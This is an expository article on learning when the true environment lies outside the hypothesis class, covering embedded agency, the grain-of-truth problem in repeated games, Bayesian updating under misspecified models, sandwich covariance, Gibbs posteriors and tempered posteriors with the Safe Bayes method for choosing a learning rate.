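# Learning when the true environment lies outside the hypothesis class

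## Why a learner inside the world cannot count on a true hypothesis

In the usual account of learning, an environment produces observations one after another, and a learner, human or machine, tries to predict them. The learner starts with a hypothesis class, the set of descriptions of the environment it can consider, and uses the observations to decide how much to trust each description. Many of the theorems used to justify learning methods assume that one description in the class is true. This assumption is hard to defend when the learner is itself part of the environment, and researchers in statistics, game theory and the theory of artificial agents study what such a learner should do without it.

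### Terms, on two coins

The standard method is Bayesian. Before any evidence comes in, the learner gives each hypothesis h a prior weight P(h), with the weights summing to one. After evidence e it replaces the prior with a posterior, using Bayes' rule:

P(h | e) = P(e | h) · P(h) / P(e)

A hypothesis gains weight if it gave the evidence more probability than the class did on average. The learner's predictive distribution is the average of the hypotheses' forecasts for the next observation, using their current weights.

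Suppose a learner predicts the tosses of a fair coin but has only two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 0.25 and that it is 0.75, each with prior weight 0.5. Before the first toss, its predictive probability of heads is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.5, which happens to be correct. If the first toss lands heads, the posterior weight of the 0.75 hypothesis rises to 0.75, and the predictive probability of heads rises to 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625. The forecast is now worse, even though the learner applied Bayes' rule correctly. No sequence of tosses can lead it to the hypothesis that the coin is fair, because its class does not contain that hypothesis.

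To say how much worse a forecast is, one needs a score. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what happened, in units called nats. A forecaster who always gives heads probability 0.5 loses 0.693 nats on every toss. A forecaster who follows the 0.75 hypothesis loses 0.288 when the coin lands heads and 1.386 when it lands tails, which on a fair coin averages 0.837. By symmetry the 0.25 hypothesis costs the same. The difference, 0.144 nats a toss, is the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) of either hypothesis from the truth: the expected extra log loss from forecasting with a distribution q when another distribution p generates the data,

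D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) · ln [ p(x) / q(x) ].

It is zero only when p and q agree. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of a stated comparator, usually the best member of the class. Calibration means that events forecast with probability p happen in about a fraction p of cases.

Realizability is the assumption that the true environment is in the hypothesis class, with positive prior weight if there is a prior. The two-coin learner violates it. Adding a fair coin to the class would fix this, but whoever adds it is outside the problem and already knows what the coin is like. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the problems that arise when theories of rational agents are applied to agents that live in the world they reason about. It argues that such an agent cannot view its world from outside.

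### Too small to store the world

"Embedded Agency" compares two agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and acts on only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his mind, along with every other game it might turn out to be. Emmy is an embedded agent, meaning she is inside the environment she is trying to understand. She is smaller than that environment, so she cannot store a detailed and accurate model of it. The environment also includes Emmy herself, so a complete model of it would have to contain a complete model of her, which alone would take up all the room she has.

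The best theory of an agent like Alexei is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every computable environment and gives more weight to those that short programs can produce. Under some assumptions, AIXI does reasonably well in all of them. But AIXI is not computable, so it could not exist inside any of the environments it considers. Demski and Garrabrant object that the theory gets its account of rationality by making the agent far bigger than its world.

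Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalize the point about size in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. The big world hypothesis, which comes from research on agents that never stop learning, is the idea that the world exceeds any agent in it. Their environment is a computation that can run any algorithm and follows the same local rule everywhere. One example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of the eight cells around it. An agent is an automaton running on a finite patch of the grid. They prove that the agent faces a partly hidden process with infinitely many possible states, however large its patch is.

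The argument from size settles a question about capacity, but not whether the agent could hold a true description of the grid, because a part can take longer to describe than the whole. For example, a single sentence can exactly describe a library that contains every possible page of a thousand digits, but most of its pages have no description much shorter than the page. Similarly, the rule of the Game of Life takes a few lines, and if the grid started from a simple pattern, the rule and the pattern together fix its entire history, including the history of any agent on it. Self-reference does not rule out such a description either, because a program can access its own source code by a standard construction called quining, which *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses in one of its examples.

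Demski and Garrabrant concede that an agent smaller than the world might know the true physics and the initial conditions but be able to work out the consequences only very roughly. So the literal claim that a part cannot contain a correct description of the whole is false as a general statement.

A narrower problem remains. To apply Bayes' rule, an agent needs P(e | h), the probability that a hypothesis gives to the evidence. An agent on the grid that has the correct rule written down, but cannot compute what the rule implies for its next observation, cannot score that rule against other hypotheses. If no shortcut exists, it would have to simulate the grid, itself included, faster than the grid runs. The agent can then store the true hypothesis but cannot make forecasts from it, so it cannot use evidence to adjust the hypothesis's weight. A reader commenting on *Embedded World-Models*, the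 web version of this part of the survey, proposed that the agent keep a low-resolution copy of itself for such purposes, much as people rehearse a conversation by imagining what a reasonable person would reply. That seems sensible, but it gives the agent a usable hypothesis that is false.

### Other learners in the world

More memory might narrow the gap between an agent and a passive world, but whether it helps is much less clear when the world contains other agents who are also learning. Game theorists found this difficulty well before anyone spoke of embedded agents.

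Suppose two players play the same game repeatedly. A strategy tells a player what to do after every possible history, and each player has a prior over the strategies the other might be using. Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that if each prior gives positive weight to the opponent's actual strategy, and each player chooses a best response to their own beliefs, then play comes to resemble an approximate Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player could gain much by deviating alone. Their condition on the priors is called a "grain of truth". It is realizability for both learners at once, since the true environment each must learn is the other's behaviour.

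In *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1996, published in *Econometrica* in 1997), Nachbar shows how easily the condition fails. In Matching Pennies each player shows heads or tails; Player 1 wins if the coins match and Player 2 wins if they differ. Suppose each player gives positive weight to exactly three strategies for the other: always heads, always tails, and a fair coin toss every round. If the opponent does use one of the three, the player will learn to predict them. An obvious best response for Player 1 is to open with the side that the prior makes likelier for Player 2 (either side, if the prior favours neither), then keep showing whatever Player 2 showed in the first round. If Player 2 always shows the same side, this wins every round after the first, and if Player 2 is tossing a coin, it does as well as any other strategy. Player 2's version is to show the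 opposite of Player 1's first coin in every later round. Neither of these strategies is in the class. In fact, no member of the class is a best response to any belief that gives positive weight to all three, because none of them uses what the player learns.

Suppose their priors lead both players to open with heads. Player 1 then plays heads forever and Player 2 plays tails forever, so Player 1 loses every round from the second on. Player 2's opening head rules out "always tails" and the second move, tails, rules out "always heads", which leaves Player 1 with posterior probability one on the fair coin. Every move is equally good against a fair coin, so Player 1 has no reason to change. Player 1 remains certain that the opponent is random and incurs a log loss of 0.693 nats a round, even though Player 2 keeps playing tails. The other three openings also end with one player predicting perfectly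 and the other stuck believing in the fair coin.

Adding the missing strategies to the class makes the best response more complicated, because it must then exploit those strategies too. Nachbar proves that for a wide range of games, repeating this repair never solves the problem. Call a class neutral if, roughly, it is not tailored to the payoffs or to one of the players, and it contains the trivial relabellings of its own members. All strategies with a memory of at most ten rounds form a neutral class, as do all strategies that a finite program can carry out. For a neutral class in Matching Pennies or rock-paper-scissors, no beliefs allow both players to learn to predict every strategy in the class and also to find a best response inside it. In other games without a weakly dominant strategy (one that never does worse than any alternative), the result holds if the players are impatient enough.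 Nachbar (2003) later generalized the result in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*.

Including every strategy in the class does not help either. The class then contains the best responses, but no forecasting rule can predict every strategy in it. For any rule that forecasts whether an opponent will go left or right, some strategy goes left whenever the rule gives left a probability of at most one half, and right otherwise. Against that opponent, the rule gives the actual move a probability of at most one half in every round, so its log loss is at least 0.693 nats per round. Demski and Garrabrant give a more everyday example, in which someone draws a map of an unfinished road and the builders read the map in order to prove it wrong.

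The result depends heavily on neutrality, and without it a grain of truth is possible. Leike and colleagues give an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. For each time t, their class contains the strategy that cooperates until t or until the opponent defects, and defects from then on. It also contains the version with no time limit, which starts defecting only after the opponent does. Whatever a player believes about an opponent from this class, the best plan is to cooperate until the risk that the opponent will soon defect grows too large, and then to defect. That plan is also in the class, so two such players can each have a hypothesis class that contains the other's strategy. The class is far from neutral, since it contains no strategy that starts by defecting and cooperates later. Adding tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the opponent's last move, removes this property because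 best responses then fall outside the class.

The grain-of-truth problem is to find a reasonably large class that contains the best responses to beliefs over itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes such a class as a fixed point, rich enough to contain the optimal agents defined over it. Ordinary Bayesian constructions tend to fail because the learner falls outside the class it learns about. AIXI, for example, considers only computable environments but is itself uncomputable, so two copies of AIXI would each fall outside the other's class. Leike and colleagues do build a large class that contains its own best responses, using a hypothetical oracle. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, count this as progress but still call the problem open for a class that is both general and natural. They describe the difficulty for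 a class H when the strategy that does well against everything in H lies outside H. If Alice plays a strategy from H, then Bob must play one from outside it, so at least one of them faces an opponent that their hypotheses leave out.

This problem is worse than Emmy's lack of room. Demski and Garrabrant write that realizability may be unrealistic in ordinary machine learning, but one can usually assume it without contradiction. When players reason about each other, the assumption can be inconsistent.

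### Truths beyond computation

A learner that is a program can only use hypotheses that a program can evaluate. If the physical world does something uncomputable, none of those hypotheses is exactly right. Demski and Garrabrant mention this possibility but put little weight on it, which is reasonable because a learner can lack a true hypothesis even without uncomputable physics.

The problem is more serious in mathematics. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no computable procedure can extend a sufficiently rich theory to decide every statement consistently. Likewise, no computable probability distribution is consistent with all the consequences of such a theory. A computable prior over mathematical statements therefore contains no correct hypothesis. According to Demski and Garrabrant, updating such a prior on each newly proved theorem does not bring the beliefs closer to the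 truth, and they swing wildly instead of settling.

An agent may know the right physics and still be unable to work out what follows from it. Its remaining uncertainty, called logical uncertainty, is about the consequences of its own beliefs. If the physics is rich enough to encode arithmetic, no computable prior over those consequences contains the truth, so realizability still fails even though the agent has the right physics.

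### What the learner loses

Even without realizability, a Bayesian learner's total log loss exceeds that of any hypothesis h in its class by at most −ln P(h), however long the sequence of evidence. The probability the learner gives to a whole sequence e is a weighted sum over the class, so it is at least P(h) · P(e | h), and taking logarithms gives the bound. The derivation does not require any member of the class to be true. The two-coin learner gives each hypothesis a weight of one half, so its total log loss never exceeds that of either by more than 0.693 nats. For the same reason, AIXI need not assume a computable world to forecast well by this standard. Its total log loss exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a constant set by that predictor's prior weight, whatever the world does.

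The comparison is only with members of the class, and both of the two-coin learner's hypotheses lose 0.144 nats a toss to a forecaster outside it. Whether such a guarantee is enough depends on what the learner wants the forecasts for. If it wants more than bounded predictive loss, Demski and Garrabrant list five things that can go wrong:

- The posterior can oscillate forever, moving back and forth between hypotheses.
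- The learner's probabilities may be miscalibrated.
- Its estimates of statistics such as the mean may be arbitrarily bad. In the two-coin example each hypothesis already puts the long-run share of heads 0.25 away from the truth.
- Its estimates of latent variables, the quantities a model infers but nobody observes directly, may be bad.
- It may fail to identify causal structure, and so mistake what drives what.

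## Updating by Bayes' rule and settling on the closest wrong hypothesis

The simplest response to these problems is to keep using Bayes' rule, and there is a good case for doing so. The bound on total log loss holds whether or not the class contains the truth. Under fairly general conditions, the posterior also concentrates on the hypothesis in the class that forecasts best. One can also derive the rule as the best trade-off between fitting the data and staying near the prior, without assuming that any hypothesis is true. With the alternatives, the learner usually has to choose something extra, such as a learning rate or a different loss, and may do worse than plain Bayes if it chooses badly.

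### How the weight gathers

Take two hypotheses g and h, and independent observations x₁, …, xₙ from a true distribution p. Applying Bayes' rule to all n observations gives the posterior log odds:

ln [ P(h | x₁…xₙ) / P(g | x₁…xₙ) ] = ln [ P(h) / P(g) ] + Σ ln [ h(xᵢ) / g(xᵢ) ]

Each term of the sum has expected value D(p ‖ g) − D(p ‖ h), because the part of each divergence that depends only on p cancels. By the law of large numbers, the log odds grow roughly as n times this difference. If h is closer to the truth than g in KL divergence, the odds of h against g therefore grow exponentially. In a finite class with a single KL-closest hypothesis, this holds against every other hypothesis, so the weight of the closest one tends to one. The argument does not require D(p ‖ h) to be zero.

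Suppose the two-coin learner faces a coin that lands heads with probability 0.9. The KL divergence from this coin is 0.0725 nats for the 0.75 hypothesis and 0.951 nats for the 0.25 hypothesis, so each toss adds 0.879 on average to the log odds for 0.75. After nine heads and one tail, the odds for 0.75 are 3⁸, or 6,561 to one. The learner settles on the better hypothesis, but its log loss stays 0.0725 nats per toss higher on average than that of someone who knows the bias, and more data does not lower this rate. Over a thousand tosses, the extra loss comes to about 72 nats.

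Shalizi (2009) points out in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* that Bayes' rule has the same form as the replicator equation of evolutionary theory, with hypotheses in place of organisms and likelihood in place of fitness. A hypothesis therefore only needs a higher likelihood than the others in the class to come to dominate the posterior, even if it is wrong.

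### When two wrong hypotheses tie

With a fair coin, both hypotheses are 0.144 nats from the truth, so the expected change in the log odds is zero. Each head multiplies the odds for 0.75 by three and each tail divides them by three. The log odds are therefore (heads − tails) × ln 3, which is a random walk.

A random walk's typical distance from zero grows like the square root of the number of steps. After 100 tosses, there is about a 62% chance that one of the hypotheses has more than 99% of the weight. After 10,000 tosses, the chance is about 96%. For example, 5,020 heads in 10,000 tosses is an ordinary result for a fair coin, but it gives odds of more than 10¹⁹ to one that the probability of heads is 0.75 rather than 0.25.

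With probability one, the walk also crosses zero infinitely often. The learner is thus nearly certain of one false hypothesis most of the time, but it never stops switching between the two. In the first 10,000 tosses it switches about 39 times on average, though the switches tend to cluster, with long stretches of false certainty between them. During those stretches, the average log loss per toss is close to 0.144 nats higher than it would be under the learner's initial forecast of 0.5.

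Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, give a similar example where the data come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and the class contains only normal distributions with means of at least 1 or at most −1. They prove that, under suitable conditions, the posterior concentrates near the set of tied hypotheses. The theorem does not determine how the weight divides within that set, so it is trivially true for the two-coin class, where both hypotheses are tied. Mildner (2026), in *Asymptotics of Gibbs Posterior Measures on Infinite-Dimensional Hypothesis Spaces*, describes the division among three or more tied hypotheses as a significant open problem when the prior has no point masses.

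Kleijn and van der Vaart call their example somewhat artificial, and exact ties are probably rare, but near-ties can cause the same trouble for a long time. If the coin lands heads with probability 0.51, the 0.75 hypothesis is closer and wins in the end, but the other hypothesis still has about a 15% chance of being ahead after 2,500 tosses.

### Larger classes and dependent data

In an infinite class, there may always be bad hypotheses that have not failed yet, even if each one eventually does. Shalizi gives the example of hypotheses that predict endless repetition of some finite sequence. Whatever the data so far, one of these hypotheses fits them perfectly but will almost certainly fail soon.

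Suppose the two-coin learner gives half its prior weight to such memorizers, spread evenly over all the sequences of each length. After t tosses of a fair coin, the memorizers of length t or more that still fit the data outweigh the original two hypotheses by a factor of roughly W(t) · e^(0.144t), where W(t) is the share of the memorizers' prior weight on those lengths. If W(t) shrinks only like 1/t, the memorizers end up with nearly all the posterior weight, although each has an infinite divergence from the truth. This improves the forecasts, because the surviving memorizers are almost evenly divided between heads and tails on the next toss. But it shows that the posterior need not concentrate on the KL-closest hypothesis unless the prior sufficiently limits the weight of such hypotheses.

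Berk proved the first general result for independent data in 1966, under strong restrictions on the class. Kleijn and van der Vaart extended it to infinite-dimensional classes, such as all smooth curves. Let h* be the KL-closest hypothesis, and let εₙ be a distance that shrinks to zero slowly enough that nεₙ² grows without limit. Besides some technical requirements that certain expectations be finite, their main theorem has two conditions:

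- The prior must put weight of at least e^(−Lnεₙ²), for some constant L, on hypotheses near h*. "Near" means that their expected log loss exceeds that of h* by at most εₙ², and that the squared difference in log loss also averages at most εₙ².
- The class must not be too complex. For every ε above εₙ, at most e^(nεₙ²) convex sets must suffice to cover the hypotheses at a distance between ε and 2ε from h*, and the data must be able to separate each set from h* at a rate that depends on ε.

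The posterior weight on hypotheses farther from h* than some fixed multiple of εₙ then tends to zero. A refined version gives the usual rate of 1/√n for classes with finitely many parameters. A convex class, one that contains every average of its members, has at most one KL-closest hypothesis. The two-coin class can have a tie because it is not convex.

When the hypothesis class contains the truth, the most familiar condition for convergence is that the prior puts weight near the truth. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013) use examples in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* to show that prior weight near the closest hypothesis, h*, is not enough by itself when the class does not contain the truth.

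Real observations are rarely independent, so Shalizi replaces the KL divergence with a divergence rate, the long-run average excess log loss per observation. He assumes that each hypothesis's average log loss relative to the truth converges to its rate. His example is a process that emits runs of 1s of even length, separated by runs of 0s of any length. The class contains Markov chains of every order, in which the next symbol depends on a fixed number of preceding symbols. No such chain is exactly right, because a run of 1s can be longer than any fixed number of symbols. But chains of higher order can come arbitrarily close, so the class has no closest hypothesis, and the posterior should move towards higher orders forever.

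Shalizi's conditions for convergence under misspecification relate the prior to the process that generates the data, and he doubts that conditions on the prior alone could guarantee convergence. This makes the result much less reassuring, because a learner who does not know the process cannot check whether the conditions hold.

Mildner goes further and argues that Shalizi's proofs of all but the first of his six theorems are wrong. He gives a full counterexample only to the last theorem, on the speed of convergence. It uses a fair coin, a class of coins with biases from 0.25 to 0.75, and a prior that puts so little probability near 0.5 that the posterior concentrates more slowly than the theorem says it should. He also sketches a counterexample to Shalizi's bound on forecast error, in which a single hypothesis errs forever but at exponentially growing intervals, so its average error goes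 to zero. For the central theorem, on convergence itself, Mildner shows that the proof fails and suspects that the assumptions are too weak, but he does not show that the theorem is false.

He offers a replacement that covers classes of any size and dependent data. A closest hypothesis need not exist, so let r be the lowest divergence rate that the class can approach, ignoring hypotheses with no prior weight. Any set of hypotheses whose rates all exceed r by some margin loses its posterior weight, with probability one, under three conditions. First, the prior weight outside a growing family of well-behaved hypotheses must shrink faster than e^(−rt). Second, within that family, only hypotheses with very little prior weight may fit the data much better than their long-run rates imply. Third, a hypothesis's average excess loss must not keep rising above its rate in the long run.

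The memorizers broke the first condition, since r was 0.144 and W(t) shrank too slowly. The condition becomes harder to meet as the best hypothesis gets worse, so a learner with a poor class needs a stricter prior than one whose class contains the truth. The paper is a recent preprint, and its proofs also warrant some caution.

### Bayes' rule without a true model

These theorems describe where the posterior concentrates, but not why a learner should want that posterior. P(h | e) usually means the probability that h is true, but a learner who knows that every hypothesis in its class is false cannot read it that way.

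Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, reviews another reading, which Bissiri, Holmes and Walker set out in 2016, building on work by Zellner from 1988 and others. Let the learner choose any weights q over the hypotheses so as to minimize

Σ q(h) · [ −ln P(e | h) ] + D(q ‖ P).

The first term is the average log loss of the hypotheses on the evidence, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the prior P. Substituting Bayes' rule turns this expression into D(q ‖ posterior) − ln P(e). Only the divergence depends on q, and it is zero exactly when q is the posterior, so the posterior is the unique minimizer.

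After the two-coin learner sees one head, keeping the prior weights scores 0.837. Moving all the weight to the 0.75 hypothesis scores 0.288 + 0.693 = 0.981. The posterior puts weight 0.75 on that hypothesis and scores 0.562 + 0.131 = 0.693, which no other weights can match. (The score equals −ln 0.5, the learner's own log loss on the toss.)

The usual argument for the penalty is coherence, which requires that a learner who updates on half of the data and then on the other half end up with the same weights as one who updates on all of it at once. The argument for log loss is that it is the only scoring rule that is both proper and local. A scoring rule is proper if the true distribution has the lowest expected loss, and local if the loss depends only on the probability assigned to the outcome that occurred.

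This seems to answer the objection that Bayes' rule makes no sense without a true model. But someone who cares about a different loss has no reason to accept this minimum, and the derivation does not show that the spread of the posterior is a good measure of uncertainty.

### Intervals that miss too often

People use the posterior's spread to report how well they know a quantity. When the model is correct and well behaved, the posterior approaches a normal distribution around the true parameter as data accumulate, and a 95% posterior interval contains the true value in about 95% of repeated samples.

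Kleijn and van der Vaart proved a version of this for wrong models in a second paper in 2012. The posterior again comes to resemble a normal distribution, now around the KL-closest parameter, but its width is generally wrong. The main conditions, listed in *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019), are that the log-likelihood is approximately quadratic near the limiting parameter and that the posterior concentrates at a matching rate.

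Suppose a learner estimates a mean from n independent measurements, using a normal model with variance 1, when the true variance is 4. With plenty of data, the posterior is centred on the sample mean with a standard deviation of 1/√n, so the 95% interval extends 1.96/√n to each side. But the sample mean actually varies with a standard deviation of 2/√n. The interval therefore extends only 0.98 of the sample mean's true standard deviation each way, and it covers the true mean about 67% of the time. More data makes the interval narrower but leaves the coverage at about 67%. A learner who instead assumes too large a variance gets intervals that are wider than necessary.

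In general, let H be the expected curvature of the log loss at the KL-closest parameter, and let J be the variance of its slope there from one observation to the next. The posterior variance is approximately H⁻¹/n. Across repeated samples, the best-fitting parameter has variance

H⁻¹ J H⁻¹ / n,

which statisticians call the sandwich covariance because J sits between two copies of H⁻¹. If the model is correct, then J = H and the two variances agree. In the example H is 1 and J is 4.

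When someone believes the model, a defender of Bayes' rule can fairly say that a posterior interval expresses a belief given the model and does not guarantee any frequency of success. When everyone knows the model is false, the interval does not express anyone's belief, and how often it covers the closest parameter is one of the few remaining ways to judge it. Jewson describes repairs that reshape the log-likelihood so that the posterior variance matches the sandwich variance. Changing the learning rate is simpler, but a single rate cannot in general correct the interval widths for several parameters at once.

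### Rare events and other losses

The KL-closest hypothesis can also describe most of the data poorly. Log loss grows without limit as the probability assigned to an event approaches zero, so a few events to which a hypothesis assigns almost no probability can outweigh how well it fits the rest of the data.

Suppose a sensor's readings follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, except that 1% of the time it fails and reports 100. Among normal distributions with variance 1, the KL-closest has mean 1, even though working readings average 0 and failed ones are always 100. In a starker example, a coin lands tails once in a million tosses, and the class contains only "always heads" and a fair coin. The first tail permanently rules out "always heads", so the learner predicts with the fair coin and has a log loss of 0.693 nats on every later toss.

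Whether this is a fault depends on the use. A gambler who bets all his money on "always heads" loses it at the first tail, and log loss reflects that. A scientist who wants to know what the sensor reads when it works would prefer a method that gives its failures little influence.

The traditional Bayesian remedy is a model with heavier tails, such as Student's t distribution in place of the normal. Jewson notes that in some regression problems even those tails proved too light for the method to ignore outliers. The variational form suggests a different remedy, because nothing in it requires log loss. Replacing −ln P(e | h) with another loss ℓ(e, h) gives new weights:

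q(h) ∝ P(h) · exp[ −ℓ(e, h) ]

Statisticians call this a Gibbs posterior. Mildner's theorem also covers Gibbs posteriors, and under its conditions they concentrate on the hypotheses with the lowest long-run loss.

One such loss comes from the beta-divergence, which scores a hypothesis by a power of the probability it gave to the outcome. With the parameter β greater than 1, the loss from outcome x is

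ℓ(x, h) = −h(x)^(β−1) / (β−1) + (1/β) · Σ h(y)^β,

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes y. As β falls to 1, differences in this loss between hypotheses approach differences in log loss. For larger β, an outcome to which h gave no probability costs only a finite amount. On the coin that almost always lands heads, with β = 2, each head multiplies the odds for "always heads" over the fair coin by e^0.25, and a tail divides them by e^0.75. Three more heads make up for the tail, and the learner goes on favouring "always heads".

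The same loss does not help the two-coin learner when the coin is fair. With β = 2, the log odds become (heads − tails) / 2, which is still a random walk but with smaller steps. Any loss that treats heads and tails alike leaves the two hypotheses tied.

Changing the loss also has drawbacks. If the model is correct, the beta-divergence needs more data than log loss to reach the same precision. If the model is wrong, different losses lead to different "closest" hypotheses, and the learner has to choose among them. The scale of the loss also becomes arbitrary. Multiplying a loss by ten doesn't move its minimum but makes the Gibbs posterior far more concentrated. Log loss avoids this problem because probabilities have to sum to one.

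### Getting the mean right

In regression, settling on the closest wrong hypothesis can give exactly what the learner wants. Suppose Y = f₀(X) + e, where f₀ is an unknown function and the error e is independent of X with mean zero. The learner assumes that the errors are normal with variance 1, which may be quite wrong. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that the expected extra log loss from using a function f in place of f₀ is

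½ · E[ (f(X) − f₀(X))² ].

This expression does not depend on the shape of the true error distribution. If f₀ is in the class, it is the minimizer, and under the paper's conditions the posterior concentrates on it even though every hypothesis assumes the wrong error distribution. If f₀ is not in the class, the posterior concentrates on the function closest to it in mean square, provided the class is convex and closed. For linear regression, that function is the best straight-line approximation.

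The result requires bounded functions and error tails that are not too heavy. The tail condition is unnecessary if the learner assumes Laplace errors, for which log loss grows with the distance from the prediction rather than its square. However, the learner then recovers the median of Y at each X instead of the mean.

The closest hypothesis is useful when some hypothesis in the class gets the quantity of interest right and the loss favors hypotheses that do. The two-coin class fails the first requirement, since neither hypothesis has the right frequency of heads. Regression with normal errors can meet both, though its posterior intervals may still have the wrong width. Bayesian linear regression can also go badly wrong at realistic sample sizes when the noise varies with X, violating the assumption that the errors are independent of X. This is one of the main reasons for lowering the learning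 rate.

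## Tempered posteriors and Safe Bayes

The theorems that support plain Bayes' rule require the hypothesis class not to be too complex. In 2007 Grünwald and Langford proved that when the class is too complex, the posterior may never settle on the closest hypothesis. In their example, a classification problem with an infinite class, so many bad hypotheses fitted the data by luck that most of the posterior weight stayed on bad ones forever, moving from one to another. One response is to weaken the update, so that each observation counts for less than under Bayes' rule.

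The classification example was artificial, but *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) found the same kind of failure in ordinary linear regression.

### Noise on half the points

In their simplest experiment, a fair coin decides how each point is generated. On heads, X is uniform between −1 and 1, and Y is normal noise with mean 0. On tails, X and Y are both exactly 0. The learner fits polynomials of degree up to 50, and its only wrong assumption is that the noise has the same unknown variance at every X. Even the simplest model, a constant, contains the true curve, Y = 0. With the variance set to half that of the noisy points, this curve is the KL-closest hypothesis. It also has the lowest squared error and correctly estimates its own average error.

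Grünwald and van Ommen found that ordinary Bayes performed very well when trained on the noisy points alone, but worse when the data also included points exactly on the true curve. After 100 points, about 50 of them at (0,0), the average curve under the posterior strayed well away from zero. As more data came in, the posterior moved to polynomials of higher and higher degree.

Grünwald and van Ommen's main experiment replaces the powers of X with 50 independent covariates, of which only the first four affect Y. Again half the points are noisy, and the other half have every covariate and Y equal to zero. Until it had seen about 100 points, ordinary Bayes had about three times the squared-error risk of the best hypothesis, and it also underestimated its own error. It eventually recovered, but much later with 100 covariates than with 50. With constant noise, it did very well with either number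 of covariates. They infer that with infinitely many covariates it would never recover, though they do not prove this.

A rough calculation shows how the easy points do harm. A common approximation to Bayesian model comparison subtracts a penalty of ½ ln n nats from the log-likelihood for each extra coefficient. Suppose the learner has 100 points, 50 of them noisy, and adds 45 useless covariates. Least squares with 45 coefficients removes about 90% of the noise variance from the noisy points. The coefficients don't affect the fit at the easy points, because every covariate is zero there. The log-likelihood rises by about 50 × ln 10 = 115 nats, which exceeds the total penalty of 104. If all 100 points were noisy, the same coefficients would remove only 45% of the variance and raise the log-likelihood by about 30 nats.

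At 200 points, 100 of them noisy, the 45 coefficients improve the fit by about 60 nats, less than the penalty of 119, so the simple model wins again. But a learner with 100 covariates could now add 95 useless ones and improve the fit by about 300 nats, more than the penalty of 252, so with a larger class the failure persists at larger sample sizes.

### Hypercompression

This failure seems to conflict with the bound that keeps the learner's total log loss close to that of the best hypothesis. For a single hypothesis with curve f and noise variance σ², the expected log loss is

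E[ (Y − f(X))² ] / (2σ²) + ½ ln(2πσ²).

A hypothesis with nearly the lowest log loss must therefore have nearly the lowest squared error. The learner in the experiment had a low log loss and a high squared error.

This happens because the learner forecasts with an average of many hypotheses, and the average can be unlike any of them. Each hypothesis assumes constant noise, with a small variance because its curve fits much of the real noise. The curves nearly agree at X = 0 and spread apart elsewhere, so their average is a narrow forecast at 0 and a wider one elsewhere. This resembles the true pattern of noise more closely than any single hypothesis does. The improvement at X = 0 outweighs the loss from the wrong curve at other points.

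Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression, because a lower log loss corresponds to a shorter encoding of the data. At about 90 points, the learner's total log loss was more than 30 nats below that of the best hypothesis. This would almost never happen if the model and prior were right. When the data come from a hypothesis h, the ratio of the mixture's probability for the data to h's probability has an expected value of one. The chance that the mixture's log loss is at least K nats lower than h's is then at most e^(−K), which for K = 30 is about one in ten trillion.

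The two-coin learner's first forecast, which beats both of its hypotheses on a fair coin, is a small example of the same effect.

None of this is a problem if only log loss matters, and Grünwald and van Ommen recommend ordinary Bayes in that case. Weakening the update is meant for other goals, such as finding the best curve, which require the posterior to concentrate on hypotheses that are individually good.

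### Lowering the learning rate

The tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power η, the learning rate:

P_η(h | e) = P(e | h)^η · P(h) / Σ_g P(e | g)^η · P(g)

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the learner never moves from the prior. In between, each observation changes the log odds between two hypotheses by η times the usual amount. For a normal model with a fixed variance, tempering is the same as assuming a variance 1/η times as large. The learner who assumed a variance of 1 when the true variance was 4 would get correct intervals with η = 0.25.

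A lower learning rate can also stop bad hypotheses from gaining too much posterior weight by chance. Let h* be the best hypothesis in the class. Under Bayes' rule, an observation x multiplies the odds of another hypothesis h against h* by h(x)/h*(x). The expected value of this multiplier is one if h* is true, which limits how often the odds can rise far in h's favor, but it can exceed one if h* is false.

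Suppose the two-coin learner predicts a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6, so that 0.75 is the best hypothesis. Each head divides the odds for 0.25 by three and each tail multiplies them by three, so the expected multiplier per toss is 0.6/3 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.4. The odds for 0.25 still tend to zero with probability one, but rare runs of tails raise them enough to keep the average multiplier above one. With only two hypotheses, such runs delay convergence on 0.75. In a very large class, some bad hypothesis may nearly always be having a lucky run.

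Tempering changes the expected multiplier to 0.6 × 3^(−η) + 0.4 × 3^η, which is at most one when η is no more than about 0.37. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (Wu and Martin, 2020) gives another interpretation of this condition. When it holds for every hypothesis, the tempered posterior is also the ordinary posterior for a different class, which contains the truth. But writing down that class requires knowing the true distribution and h*, so the learner has to choose η some other way.

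### How Safe Bayes chooses the rate

An obvious approach is to try several rates and keep the one whose predictive distribution had the lowest total log loss. Grünwald and van Ommen found that this tends to choose a rate close to 1, because hypercompression lowers the log loss. Their method, Safe Bayes, which Grünwald introduced in 2012, uses a different score:

1. Choose a grid of learning rates. The main experiment used 1, 2^(−1/3), 2^(−2/3) and so on down to 2^(−8).
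2. For each rate, go through the data in order. Before each new point, compute the tempered posterior from the points that came before it.
3. Compute each hypothesis's log loss on the new point and average these losses using the posterior weights. This is the expected loss from drawing one hypothesis at random and forecasting with it alone.
4. Add up these averages over all the points and choose the rate with the smallest total, or the largest such rate if there is a tie.

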